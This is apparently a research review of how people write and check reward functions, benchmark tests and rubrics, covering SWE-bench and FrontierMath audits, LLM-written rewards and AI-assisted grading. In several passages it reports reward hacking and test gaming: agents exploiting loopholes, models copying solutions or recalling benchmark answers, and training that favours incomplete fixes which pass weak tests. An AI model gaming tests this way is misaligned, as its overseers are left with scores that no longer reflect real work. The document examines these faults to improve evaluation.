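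Some experts may never have seen their function fail. Each new agent got a random placement of food and water, and only four of the 12 possible placements put them in opposite corners. An expert who trained three agents had a (2/3)³ ≈ 30% chance of seeing none of those four. The bonus also depended on how well a single trained agent did, so an expert could reasonably submit a function that trained agents quickly in most placements and failed in the rest.

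But the experts' comments suggest that many of them didn't consider how rewards accumulate. Of the 30, 83% described ranking the states from best to worst and giving them numbers in that order, and only 30% mentioned that rewards add up or that the agent might visit some states more than others. One expert who did mention this said that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was "not the way to go", because the agent would collect it at the water instead of looking for food. But that expert's own reward function gave 0.5 for that state, and it failed when the food and water were in opposite corners.

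The experts could have avoided the problem by using the task metric itself as the reward, with 1 for each fed step and 0 otherwise, because every available algorithm could learn from it. All but one of the 30 added something to it, perhaps out of habit, since such a simple reward gives an agent too little to learn from in many real tasks. In a separate survey of 24 practitioners, 92% said they had used trial and error to design their latest reward function.

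Trial and error can also produce a reward function that suits only one algorithm or group of settings, which Booth and colleagues call overfitting. They trained new agents on every function each expert had tried, using three standard algorithms. They counted an expert's final function as overfitted if another of that person's functions did clearly better with at least one algorithm. By this measure, 15 of 22 experts (68%) overfitted, excluding those who had tried only one function or whose final function failed even in the easier placements. One expert had tried a function that kept agents fed for about 28 steps per episode under one of these algorithms, but submitted one that kept them fed for only 0.2.

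The 68% figure is probably high. "Clearly better" meant only four more fed steps in a 200-step episode. The average expert tried about four functions, so the final one was compared with three others under three algorithms. The researchers also ignored the algorithm that the expert had chosen. The result shows that experts often discarded a function that would have worked better in another set-up, but it doesn't show that they chose badly for their own.

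### Rewards in published research on self-driving cars

Researchers who publish a reward function have far more than an hour to work on it. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined the reward functions in 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, most of them from leading conferences and journals. They developed eight checks for common faults, and most of the reward functions failed the first three.

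The first check is whether the reward encourages a particular way of driving instead of measuring the outcome, without a good argument that this is safe. The next is whether the reward ranks two trips the same way people do when it is obvious which was better. Another is to find the crash rate at which driving and staying parked are equally good under the reward, which was one in six in the earlier example, and compare it with the risk people would accept. The remaining checks cover loopholes that trained agents exploit, outcomes the designer left out or counted twice, tuning by trial and error, and incomplete descriptions.

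In 13 of the 19 papers, the reward encouraged a driving style, such as keeping to the centre of the lane, overtaking other cars or steering straight. One reward penalised changing lanes, which is reasonable on an empty road but discourages the car from moving over when a pedestrian behaves unpredictably.

Knox and colleagues acknowledge that distinguishing driving styles from outcomes is partly subjective. You also can't tell from a failed check how badly a car trained on that reward would drive. But the survey makes it harder to blame the experts' mistakes in the food-and-water world on the time limit. According to Booth and colleagues, all of the surveyed papers reported designing their rewards by trial and error. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which also covers driving, still found that researchers pay too little attention to reward design.

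### People with no training in AI

*Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025) tested whether beginners do much worse than experts, and whether people find it easier to describe a goal than to assign points. The participants were recruited online, and most had never taken an AI course. In this study, a goal is a list of facts that should be true at the end of a task, such as where a suitcase should be. A reward is a table of points for taking a particular action while a particular fact is true.

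Fifteen people watched short videos of a robot moving a suitcase, a set of blocks being stacked and a battery-powered car collecting a passenger. For each video, they filled in a goal list and a reward table that should each lead to the behaviour shown. Each task had six or seven facts and four or five actions, one of which was to end the task. For example, a table could give 50 points for ending the task while the robot was holding the suitcase. A program worked out the best behaviour under each table, and the table counted as correct if that behaviour matched the video.

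| Version of the study | People | Correct goals | Correct rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main study | 15 | 17.8% | 46.7% |
| Videos also highlighted facts that stopped being true | 5 | 73.3% | 66.7% |
| Suitcase task only, with points for facts and not for actions | 15 | 66.7% | 66.7% |

Goals did badly in the main study largely because people mistakenly listed facts that were true along the way, such as "the robot is holding the suitcase", even though the robot had put the suitcase down by the end. No behaviour could satisfy such a list. This mistake matters less in a reward table, because points for picking up the suitcase may do no harm if the robot also gets points for delivering it.

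The advantage of rewards disappeared when the videos made clear which facts were no longer true. But that version had only five participants, and the difference between 73.3% and 66.7% is one answer out of 15.

The last version removed the actions from the reward table, and the two formats tied. Rani and colleagues conclude that the actions had made rewards easier to write. This is hard to reconcile with the share of correct rewards, which was higher without actions (66.7%) than in the main study (46.7%). The last version also used only one of the three tasks, and that task may have been easier.

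How easy people found a task was a poor guide to how well they did it. In the main study, participants took 81% longer to write rewards than goals and found writing rewards more demanding, and 87% said goals were easier. However, participants got far more of the goals wrong.

Another 15 people did the reverse task. They saw a correct goal list or reward table and picked which of three videos it would produce. They were right 93% of the time with goal lists and 91% with reward tables, compared with 33% for guessing.

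### Why the beginners look as good as the experts

The beginners in the main study wrote correct reward tables 46.7% of the time. The share of experts whose functions worked in every placement was also 46.7% (14 of 30), but the match is a coincidence, and the two figures measure different things.

A beginner's table had to work once, in the scene the person had just watched, while an expert's function had to work on 12 maps in a world where the agent became thirsty at random. The experts also had to imagine what the agent might do, while the beginners had seen the behaviour they wanted.

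The most important difference may be that agents in the beginners' tasks couldn't get stuck in loops, so they couldn't collect a small reward over and over. The experts' functions usually failed this way, with the agent standing at the water and drinking repeatedly.

The action for ending the task also made rewards much more like goals. Rani and colleagues prove that any correct goal can become a correct reward if the agent gets points for ending the task when the listed facts are true, and nothing otherwise. Discounting then makes the agent prefer shorter routes. With a discount factor of 0.9, 50 points are worth 50 × 0.9⁵ = 29.5 after five steps and 21.5 after eight. Someone could write this reward without thinking about how points add up.

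Rani and colleagues also scored the tables leniently. Under four of the 45 tables, other behaviours were just as good as the one in the video, but these tables were counted as correct. Counting them as incorrect lowers the share of correct tables from 46.7% to 37.8%. Under the paper's formal definition, even a table of zeros would be correct, because it makes every behaviour equally good.

The 91% for reading rewards comes from a task in which people had to recognise the right behaviour among three videos. This is easier than working out unaided what an agent will do, because somebody else has already thought of the possible behaviours. The food-and-water designer had trouble imagining an agent that drinks all day.

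Rani and colleagues call their findings preliminary, and the sample is small, with 45 answers from 15 people for each format. The study is reasonable evidence that ordinary people can follow a table of points in a tiny, predictable task, but it provides very little evidence about whether they could do what the experts failed to do.

### Choosing between two reward functions

A practitioner often designs a reward for someone else, such as a doctor or a driver, who knows good behaviour when they see it but can't write a reward function. The practitioner can use the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient to check a reward against that person's ranking of different behaviours. The full formula allows for ties:

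$$\text{coefficient} = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X)(P+Q+Y)}}$$

P is the number of pairs in the same order, Q the number in the opposite order, X the number tied only under the reward, and Y the number tied only in the person's ranking. The result is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for opposite rankings.

Muslimani and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose reward was higher for driving than for staying parked, even if one trip in ten ended in a crash. Most people would rather the car stayed parked.

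| Order | Person | Reward function (expected return) |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Safe trip | Safe trip (10) |
| Second | Staying parked | Crashing one time in ten (4) |
| Third | Crashing one time in ten | Staying parked (0) |
| Worst | Certain crash | Certain crash (−50) |

Four options make six pairs. The person's ranking matches the reward's on five of them, so the coefficient is (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67. If the return for a crash were −90, the risky policy would average 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 90 = 0, the same as staying parked. The two would tie, and the coefficient would rise to 5 / √(6 × 5) = 0.91.

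The coefficient counts every pair equally, which is a weakness. The only disagreement here is over whether a car that crashes one time in ten should be on the road, and a designer couldn't tell that from the 0.67 alone.

Muslimani and colleagues tested whether the coefficient helps by having 11 reinforcement learning practitioners choose between pairs of reward functions for the food-and-water world. The participants first passed a quiz on the rules, played the game and watched 12 recorded episodes that a "domain expert" had ranked. They then had to pick, from each pair, the function that better fitted the expert's preferences. A choice counted as right if agents trained on that function did better than agents trained on the other. Every participant made some choices with each kind of help.

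| What participants saw | Right choices | Workload (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| The two functions only | 65% | 3.2 |
| The functions and their coefficients | 93% | 2.0 |
| The functions, their coefficients and a chart comparing the rankings | 95% | 1.8 |

Without help, 55% of the practitioners did no better than chance. One complained that it was "very hard to just look at the reward function and guess what will happen".

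Yet the flaw was visible in the functions themselves. They were written in Booth and colleagues' study or were rescaled versions of functions written there. In all 12 pairs on the published list, the better function gives less reward for being hungry but not thirsty, so anyone following that rule would have chosen correctly every time. The differences in performance were also large. In 11 of the pairs, agents trained on the worse function were fed for fewer than two steps per episode, compared with about 30 to 50 for the better one. Three participants chose correctly every time without help, but most missed the same kind of mistake that the experts had made when writing reward functions.

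The 93–95% figure is less impressive than it looks because participants only had to pick the function with the higher coefficient, which nearly gave them the answer. The researchers also ranked the episodes by the number of fed steps, the same measure that decided which function was better, instead of using a human expert's ranking. The experiment therefore shows that practitioners will use a good summary when they have one, but not that a real expert's ranking would produce a summary this good.

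A real expert would also need time to make the ranking, but 12 episodes may be enough for a rough answer. In this small world, coefficients based on 12 episodes had an average correlation of 0.83 with those based on 1,200, and the correlation rose to 0.93 with 25 episodes. The researchers deliberately chose episodes with a mix of poor, middling and good behaviour, and a less varied selection could miss serious faults.

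### Tuning eight weights

Choosing between two finished reward functions is easier than writing one. In the later Lunar Lander study, Muslimani and colleagues tested whether the coefficient also helps people write reward functions. They asked 11 practitioners to find eight weights that matched an expert's preferences. All 11 saw the return each video clip received under their weights, and six, chosen at random, also saw the coefficient, which updated whenever they changed a weight.

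Agents trained on the final rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time in the group with the coefficient and 20% of the time in the group without it. The individual results were uneven, and are sorted here by the coefficient of each person's final reward.

| Saw the coefficient? | Final coefficient | Landed on the pad | Adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 0.24 | 0% | 79 |
| No | 0.41 | 0% | 54 |
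| Yes | 0.42 | 0% | 16 |
| No | 0.61 | 0% | 21 |
| Yes | 0.62 | 100% | 5 |
| No | 0.64 | 99% | 86 |
| No | 0.68 | 0% | 8 |
| Yes | 0.73 | 17% | 55 |
| Yes | 0.75 | 60% | 19 |
| Yes | 0.76 | 100% | 80 |
| Yes | 0.81 | 99% | 89 |

The 20% comes from one person whose reward worked and four whose rewards failed completely. One more success would have doubled the group's average. The difference between the groups was statistically significant (p = 0.042 on a one-sided test), but with so few people it gives only a rough idea of how much the coefficient helps. The size of the benefit is also a little surprising, because the coefficient only added up results that people in the other group could get by checking each pair themselves.

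Making more adjustments didn't guarantee success. People made 44 on average with the coefficient and 50 without it, but one person succeeded after five and another failed after 79. A higher coefficient didn't guarantee success either. The lander never landed on the pad with a reward that scored 0.68, but always did with one that scored 0.62.

Those two rewards were very similar. Both gave 10 for a safe landing, −10 for a crash, 1 for each leg that touched down and the same weight to getting closer to the pad. The one that failed also subtracted 0.1 for every step on which the lander used its main engine, with the same penalty for the side engines, and penalised tilting ten times as heavily as the other did. A lander that used its main engine for 200 steps would lose 20 points, so a safe landing would be worth 10 − 20 = −10, about the same as crashing immediately. This is easy to miss when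 reading the weights one at a time, though it may not be why the reward failed.

Three of the five people whose landers never reached the pad had given a weight the wrong sign. Two rewarded the lander for moving away from the pad, and one rewarded it for crashing. The person who rewarded crashing may have taken the expert's preferences too literally. When both landers in a pair failed, the expert preferred one that crashed quickly to one that wasted fuel hovering before crashing. That preference is sensible for comparing two failures, but a reward for crashing applies to every flight, including those that could have ended safely.

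Another participant rewarded only a safe landing and set every other weight to zero. This reward had a coefficient of 0.73, but the lander reached the pad only 17% of the time. The reward didn't depend on where the lander touched down, and it gave no feedback until the lander had landed safely. Either problem could explain the result.

Muslimani and colleagues also had a program fit the weights to the expert's choices, using a version of the coefficient that it could optimise directly. Agents trained on the program's rewards landed on the pad 70% of the time, significantly more often than those trained on rewards from practitioners without the coefficient and about as often as those trained on rewards from practitioners with it. The program learned from all 148 of the expert's comparisons, while the practitioners saw 15. Even so, the result suggests that people should compare flights and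 let a program set the weights.

Someone still has to decide which features the reward should include. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, propose a process that would let non-experts as well as experts do this. A person starts with a task description, lists what matters and turns that list into measurable outcomes. An algorithm picks a small set of those outcomes as reward terms, and the person then answers preference questions that narrow down the weights.

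All of these methods depend on a reliable ranking. If an expert has the wrong preferences or judges the clips badly, a higher coefficient only means that the reward reproduces those mistakes more closely. Chatbot raters often disagree with one another and sometimes with themselves, so a single expert's ranking may be an unreliable standard for tasks less clear-cut than landing on a pad.

### Watching the trained agent

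People usually check a reward function by training an agent on it and watching what happens, but they can misjudge what they see.

For *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), two of the paper's authors watched videos of trained agents and rated how well each had completed its task. Their ratings correlated well with the benchmark's scores for simple robot-arm tasks such as pressing a button (0.78). The correlation fell to 0.36 for simulated care tasks, such as scratching a patient's itch, and to 0.26 for humanoid robots that had to walk or crawl. The raters agreed well about completion overall (0.83), so asking a third person might not have helped much.

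Some of what matters can't be seen on video. One robot scored well at scratching an itch, but a viewer would need a force reading to know that at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with over 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms.

People watching videos of a robot sometimes notice failures that the reward function misses. The benchmark's reward for walking and crawling gave nine trained humanoids at least 75% of the maximum score, but the raters found all nine unnatural. The researchers then wrote simple scripts that got similar scores by making the robot hop while facing backwards or rock in place. The correlations are rough because there were only two raters, who were also authors, but the scripts are solid evidence that a robot can score well without walking or crawling properly.

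### Explaining the reward

Explanations might help people understand a reward without first training an agent, and researchers have tried several kinds. In one study of a strategy game, people saw bars that split the expected reward at each decision into its parts, along with maps of what the agent was paying attention to. People in another study saw examples of an agent's behaviour and then had to identify the best course of action under its reward. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a robot arm names the feature it is unsure about, such as a nearby laptop, before asking a person to demonstrate what it should do.

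In *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021), Sanneman and Shah review the earlier experiments and find none that compared a broad range of explanations across several tasks. They also find no comprehensive way to measure whether a person understands a reward function. Such a measure matters because an explanation can make people feel that they understand without improving their predictions. The beginners who found goals easier but got more of them wrong had a similar problem.

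Learned reward models are harder to explain. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) used saliency methods, which highlight the parts of an input that most affect a model's output. These methods usefully showed that learned rewards often relied on incidental features of the environment. But they also often highlighted changes in the reward that didn't matter, so a developer who trusted the highlights could spend time on harmless quirks.

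### Rewards written by language models

If people are bad at writing reward functions, a language model might write them instead. *Eureka* (2023) made this approach popular. A language model, GPT-4 in the main experiments, reads a description of the task and the simulated environment's code, then writes several reward functions as short programs. The system trains an agent on each function, keeps the function whose agent did best, and gives the model statistics from its training. The model then revises the function, and the cycle repeats.

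Eureka's rewards did at least as well as human-written ones on every task in one group of robot simulations and on 15 of 20 tasks in another. They often had little in common with the human rewards, and some of the best were negatively correlated with them. A person who judged these rewards by how sensible they looked might have rejected them.

The model probably succeeds because it gets many more attempts than a person, not because it can predict what a reward function will do. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* shows one round of Eureka on the button-pressing task. The model wrote eight functions, all of which ran without errors. Agents trained on the best one succeeded 89% of the time, while agents trained on the worst never did. The experts in the food-and-water study tried about four functions each and had to choose among them within an hour.

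The human rewards in these comparisons may not be the best that people can do either. *RDA* (2026), a successor to Eureka, uses the rewards that came with its benchmarks as examples of expert work. For the humanoid tasks, these include the kind of reward a robot can satisfy by hopping backwards. Beating a human-written reward on such a benchmark doesn't show that the model's reward is closer to what anyone wanted. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tested six existing methods and two new ones that it introduces, and none consistently produced behaviour that was both successful and natural on the care and humanoid tasks.

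RDA also replaces the benchmark's score with a model that uses images to rate whether the agent completed the task. No one has to write a scoring rule, but the model can't detect contact forces from images any better than a human viewer can. RDA's results were less consistent on the care and humanoid tasks, where the two human raters had also struggled.

*ENPIRE* (2026) divides the work differently, with a coding agent building rewards for real robots. To create a reward for fastening a zip tie, people recorded a few minutes of successes and failures, labelled them and specified how accurate and how fast the reward had to be. The agent wrote and tested the program that recognises a fastened tie. It could study its mistakes on the labelled examples, but it couldn't train on them or change how the researchers calculated its score.

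People in this arrangement only have to recognise a fastened zip tie, which almost anyone can do, rather than predict how rewards will add up over a course of behaviour. But a few minutes of video may not include a tie that looks fastened but comes loose when pulled, and a reward function that accepted such a tie would then still pass the test.

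## How well do people check the tests and rubrics used as rewards?

Developers now often train language models against unit tests, answer keys and rubrics, so anyone who checks one of these is checking a reward function. A test that passes broken code rewards failed work, just as a test that passes a loose zip tie does.

AI companies rarely publish the tests they train on, so the best public evidence comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing models. Benchmarks use the same kinds of graders as training, and the popular ones probably get more scrutiny than most training tasks.

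A grader can fail correct work (*false rejection*) or pass wrong work (*false acceptance*). A misprint in an answer key can cause false rejection. An example of false acceptance is a sorting program that returns its input unchanged and passes because the only test is a list already in order.

### What three reviewers missed

SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark, consists of real programming tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. A model gets a problem report and the code as it stood before the human fix, then writes its own fix without seeing the tests. Its fix has to pass the tests that came with the human fix, without breaking anything that worked before.

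The projects' contributors wrote those tests to check one fix, so the tests can fail a different fix that works just as well. In one task, a user had reported that a function ignored one of its settings. The tests required a warning with the exact wording the contributors had settled on in a discussion the model couldn't see.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes an attempt to remove SWE-bench tasks with vague descriptions or tests that reject valid fixes. OpenAI had 93 Python developers who had passed a qualifying test screen 1,699 tasks. Three developers separately rated each task from 0 to 3 on both problems. OpenAI dropped any task that even one developer rated 2 or higher on either problem, or flagged for another major problem. This removed 68.3% of the tasks, and 500 of the rest became SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o's best score was 33.2% on the new set, compared with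 16% on the old one. The new set had a larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as one would expect if unfair tests had been rejecting valid fixes.

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of whether the models or the tests caused the remaining failures. The audit covered 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. The audit found serious faults in at least 59.4% of these tasks.

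| Fault | Tasks | Share of the 138 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require a particular way of writing the fix | 49 | 35.5% |
| Tests check for features that the description leaves out | 26 | 18.8% |
| Other | 7 | 5.1% |

One task was to make a diagram-drawing tool read Python's type hints. The tests tried to load a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the description, so they failed any fix that used another name. Another task came from a human fix for three separate problems. The tests checked all three, but the description covered only one.

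The 59.4% fault rate covers only the 138 tasks OpenAI audited, or 27.6% of the benchmark. OpenAI chose those tasks because models often failed them, which is what a faulty test would cause. The audit found 82 faulty tasks, about 16% of the full 500. The other 362 tasks may have faults too, but their tests are unlikely to reject every reasonable fix, because o3 solved those tasks consistently.

In an earlier review, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that roughly 5–10% of tasks were invalid, which is lower than even 16%. It noted that the estimate depends on how much a programmer should be expected to know about a project's conventions.

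One objection was enough to remove a task in 2024, so all three developers who reviewed each of the 82 faulty tasks must have let it through. A rough calculation suggests that each reviewer missed about 41% of faulty tasks. If every task OpenAI removed was faulty, along with 16% of those that survived, then about 7% of all faulty tasks got past three reviewers, which matches a 41% miss rate if they missed faults independently (0.41³ ≈ 0.07). The true miss rate would be higher if OpenAI removed many sound tasks, as it thinks it did, and lower if all three reviewers tended to miss the same subtle faults.

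OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a new setting called `edit_only`, which the description didn't clearly ask for. The model's chain of thought included the setting and roughly which version of the software had introduced it. Passing an unfair test can therefore be a sign that a model saw the answer in training. Every model OpenAI probed could reproduce the human fix or exact details of the description for at least some tasks. The company stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro.

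### The replacement had similar faults

OpenAI withdrew that recommendation in July 2026. The best models' scores on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of those tasks are broken.

This time, an automated filter read the instructions, the tests and models' attempts at each task, and flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents then investigated each flagged task several times. They could run the tests and read the surrounding code, which helped them tell a missing requirement from one that a programmer could work out. A researcher read the agents' summaries and made the final decision. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and formed their own views before looking at the automated analysis.

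| | Agents and a researcher | Five engineers per task |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks judged broken | 200 (27.4%) | 249 (34.1%) |
| Tasks whose main fault was tests that let incomplete fixes pass | 4.1% | 9.4% |

The engineers found more faults of both kinds, and the largest gap was in false acceptance. They may have noticed more faults or applied a stricter standard, and there is no way to tell which without a ground truth. The filter had already pointed them to suspicious tasks, so the table doesn't show how many faults engineers would find on their own. Neither group reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the estimate leaves out any faults the filter missed.

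### Errors in an answer key

FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, suggests that answer keys are not easier to check than unit tests, even though a mathematics problem can have a single right answer. Models submit a short program that returns their answer, and the benchmark checks it automatically.

Expert mathematicians reviewed each problem when Epoch AI built the benchmark. Epoch then had a random sample reviewed again and found errors in about 1 problem in 20. In another article, Epoch said it knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of problems but assumed 10% had errors, to be safe.

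In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that Epoch believed most of the flags were right. After people reviewed the problems thoroughly, Epoch released a corrected version on 12 June that addressed errors in 42% of the original problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, Epoch corrected 135 of 350 problems and removed another 12.

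The earlier figure of 1 in 20 came from a random sample, so Epoch hadn't picked unusually good problems. The mathematicians must have missed most of the errors, unless they defined errors much more narrowly. The problems can take a researcher hours or days to solve, and a reviewer who doesn't solve one from scratch may not notice a mistake in the official solution.

*FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article from the consultancy Digital Applied, reports that scores rose on the corrected set while the ranking of models stayed much the same. GPT-5.5's score on the hardest tier rose from about 35% to 72.5%. This suggests that correct answers had been marked wrong because of errors in the old key, but those errors can't explain the whole increase. GPT-5.5 originally got about 18 of the tier's 50 problems right. Even if all 12 corrected problems had gone from wrong to right, and it had failed all 7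 removed problems, its new score would be 30 out of 43, or about 70%. So the two runs probably differed in some other way too.

Models also miss many errors. The Decoder's *AI models confidently solve problems that have no solution* describes SOOHAK, a benchmark that includes 99 mathematics problems with contradictions or missing assumptions. The best model pointed out the flaw in just under half of them. In an audit, though, people can give a model the official solution and tell it to look for errors, which may make errors easier to find.

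### Why false rejections come to light first

People usually look for faulty tests when a good model fails. When a wrong program passes, the score rises and nobody has a reason to look, so the search tends to miss tests that are too lenient. This bias grows as models improve. Suppose a benchmark has 80 sound tasks, 10 whose tests fail everything and 10 whose tests pass everything. A model that solves all the sound tasks fails only the 10 whose tests fail everything, so checking its failures won't reveal the 10 whose tests pass everything.

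| Sound tasks the model solves | Total failures | Failures due to a faulty test | Total passes | Passes due to a faulty test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 of 80 | 50 | 20% | 50 | 20% |
| 72 of 80 | 18 | 56% | 82 | 12% |
| 76 of 80 | 14 | 71% | 86 | 12% |

Once the model is good, a reviewer who checks a few of its failures will soon find a test that is too strict. Most of the tests it passes will be sound, and the reviewer will have to read each passing program closely to find out whether it works.

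OpenAI's reviews of SWE-bench Verified had the same bias. In 2024, the rating form asked developers directly whether the tests would reject valid fixes, but developers could report tests that would accept bad fixes only in a box for other problems. The 2026 audit covered tasks that models often failed, so it was poorly suited to finding tests that accept bad fixes. Epoch AI warned that programs can pass the tests and still introduce new bugs, which would make benchmark scores too high. The audits therefore provide much better evidence about how often tests reject correct work than about how often they accept wrong work.

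Even a test that checks a program perfectly can't show where the program came from. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. The copied code may have been correct even though the models hadn't solved the tasks themselves.

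### What each fault does to training

A faulty benchmark can still rank models correctly if its faults hurt them all equally. In training, the same faults affect what a model learns. If a grader made its mistakes at random, the average advantage of correct work would be

$$\text{reward for correct work} - \text{reward for wrong work} = (1 - \text{false rejection rate}) - \text{false acceptance rate}$$

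If a test rejects 20% of correct answers and accepts 10% of incorrect ones, the average reward is 0.8 for a correct answer and 0.1 for an incorrect one, a gap of 0.7 instead of 1. If those errors were random, training would be slower but would still favour correct work. But a unit test normally gives the same verdict every time it runs on the same code, so its mistakes don't average out.

Many training methods have a model attempt each task several times, then reinforce the attempts that score above the group's average. Suppose a model writes eight correct fixes for the diagram-drawing tool, and none uses the name `get_annotation`. All eight score 0, so none beats the average and the model learns nothing from the task. If one fix happens to use the name, it scores 1 and the average is 0.125. Training then reinforces that fix and discourages the other seven, which work just as well, so the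 model learns to guess the names the original programmer chose.

Now suppose the tests are too weak. Of the eight attempts, two are complete fixes, four are incomplete but pass, and two fail. The average reward is 0.75, so every passing attempt scores 0.25 above it, whether or not the fix is complete. Training reinforces each passing attempt equally, and the incomplete fixes gain more in total because there are twice as many. Eventually every attempt may pass, and the reward then does nothing to push the model toward complete fixes.

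This is why a low false acceptance rate before training isn't very reassuring. Even if only 1% of a model's wrong programs pass, training makes programs like those more common, and some systems end up deliberately exploiting such gaps in the tests. False rejections waste tasks and teach odd habits, but a developer can at least see that the score isn't rising. False acceptances are harder to notice because they raise the score, as real improvement would.

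*CogEvol* (2026) reports both faults in one project that trained models to write interactive web pages for lessons. An automatic check filtered the example pages for quality before training. When the developers audited the rejected pages, they found the check recognised sliders but missed other valid controls, such as checkboxes and drop-down menus. They restored 4,412 pages, more than half of those rejected.

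The reward in a later stage of training had the opposite fault and gave high scores to games that looked convincing but were unplayable. The developers added a program that tried out the controls. On a benchmark that also tries out the controls, the model trained on the old reward scored 18.8 out of 100 for games, compared with 57.6 for the released model. Human testers also found 10% of pages unusable, down from 25%. The developers then made it a rule to measure whether a page worked by running it, instead of asking a model to judge how it looked.

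### Do experts apply rubrics consistently?

A computer can run a unit test, but a person or a model has to decide whether an answer meets each criterion in a rubric. A rubric with good criteria can therefore still fail because graders read it differently.

In their study of AI news answers, Goldfarb and colleagues measured how consistently experts applied written standards. Senior experts explained how they judged examples, and a small group turned their reasoning into criteria with rating scales. Other experts then applied the criteria. When these experts kept disagreeing about a criterion, the researchers took this as a sign that its wording was unclear and revised it.

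Krippendorff's α measures agreement, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. F1 again measures how well the automated judge matched the experts' consensus. The study reports two results for source quality.

| What the experts judged | Agreement between experts (α) | Automated judge against consensus (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Source quality, first measure | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Source quality, second measure | 0.69 | 0.97 |
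| Neutrality | 0.72 | 0.86 |

The experts agreed well but far from perfectly, even after the researchers revised the standards to make agreement easier. The judge did best on the measure where the experts agreed least, possibly because F1, like simple agreement, can be high when most items get the same verdict. If 95 of 100 sources were acceptable, a judge that approved all 100 would have an F1 of 0.97 but an α of about zero. We therefore can't tell from the two columns whether the judge was more or less consistent than an expert.

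Models without this preparation did substantially worse on every measure of source quality, and rewording their instructions didn't close the gap. So a developer can't assume that a model will apply a written standard as intended. The researchers work with a company that builds such judges, so an independent test would be more convincing.

Consistency also varies from task to task, as it did in the medical comparison by Buckley and colleagues, so a figure for one rubric is weak evidence about another, even in the same field.

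Revising a rubric until experts agree on it can also be risky. The museum curator's rubric included "engaging language that stimulates curiosity". Replacing this with "contains at least one question to the reader" would make graders agree almost every time, but a chatbot could then earn the points by adding a question to a dull answer.

High agreement among graders doesn't show that a rubric includes every criterion it needs. Suppose a rubric for answers about medicines checks the dose, timing and side effects, but not whether the medicine is safe to take with the patient's other drugs. Physicians and models could all apply it correctly and still give full marks to an answer that recommends a dangerous combination.

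## Does help from a machine make human graders more accurate?

A reviewer who overlooks a dangerous drug combination might notice it if a program pointed it out. AI companies hope this kind of help will let people keep grading work that is too long or difficult to check alone. But a grader's accuracy can rise either because the program's criticism helps her understand the work better or because she simply adopts the program's verdict.

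To tell whether graders are only copying the assistant, researchers give them items with known answers and score the items the assistant got right separately from those it got wrong. Graders who only copy the assistant improve where it is right and get worse where it is wrong.

Suppose graders working alone are right on 70% of items and the assistant is right on 85%. With its help, the graders are right on 90% of the items where it is right and 30% of those where it is wrong. Their overall accuracy is

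$$0.85 \times 0.9 + 0.15 \times 0.3 = 0.765 + 0.045 = 0.81$$

The table shows the same case for 1,000 items, assuming that unaided graders are equally accurate on both kinds.

| | Right, of the 850 the assistant gets right | Right, of the 150 it gets wrong | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 595 | 105 | 700 |
| People with the assistant | 765 | 45 | 810 |
| Assistant alone | 850 | 0 | 850 |

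Help from the assistant raises the graders' accuracy by 11 points, but they still do worse than the assistant alone. Of the items the assistant gets wrong, they get only 45 right, when they would have got 105 right without help. Most of the improvement could come from copying. Graders who copied the assistant on a random two-thirds of items and used their own judgement on the rest would be right on 90% of the items where it is right and 23% of the items where it is wrong, which is close to the result here.

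These graders correct 45 of the assistant's errors but add 85 of their own by overruling it when it is right. If they were still right on 90% of the items the assistant gets right, they would need to be right on more than 57% of the items it gets wrong to be more accurate than the assistant.

### Written critiques

CriticGPT was an early attempt to help the people who rate ChatGPT's answers. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to point out faults in code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, recorded their changes and then ranked several critiques of the altered code. Because they knew where the bugs were, they could tell which critiques had found them. OpenAI trained a reward model on these rankings and used it to train CriticGPT.

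CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did, although the reviewers had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. But it also reported nonexistent bugs and raised trivial complaints more often than the reviewers did.

Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments, which they could edit or delete, wrote much more thorough critiques than contractors working alone. The assisted critiques were no more thorough than CriticGPT's own but contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints. The contractors seem to have helped mainly by removing bad comments, and they less often pointed out problems that CriticGPT had missed.

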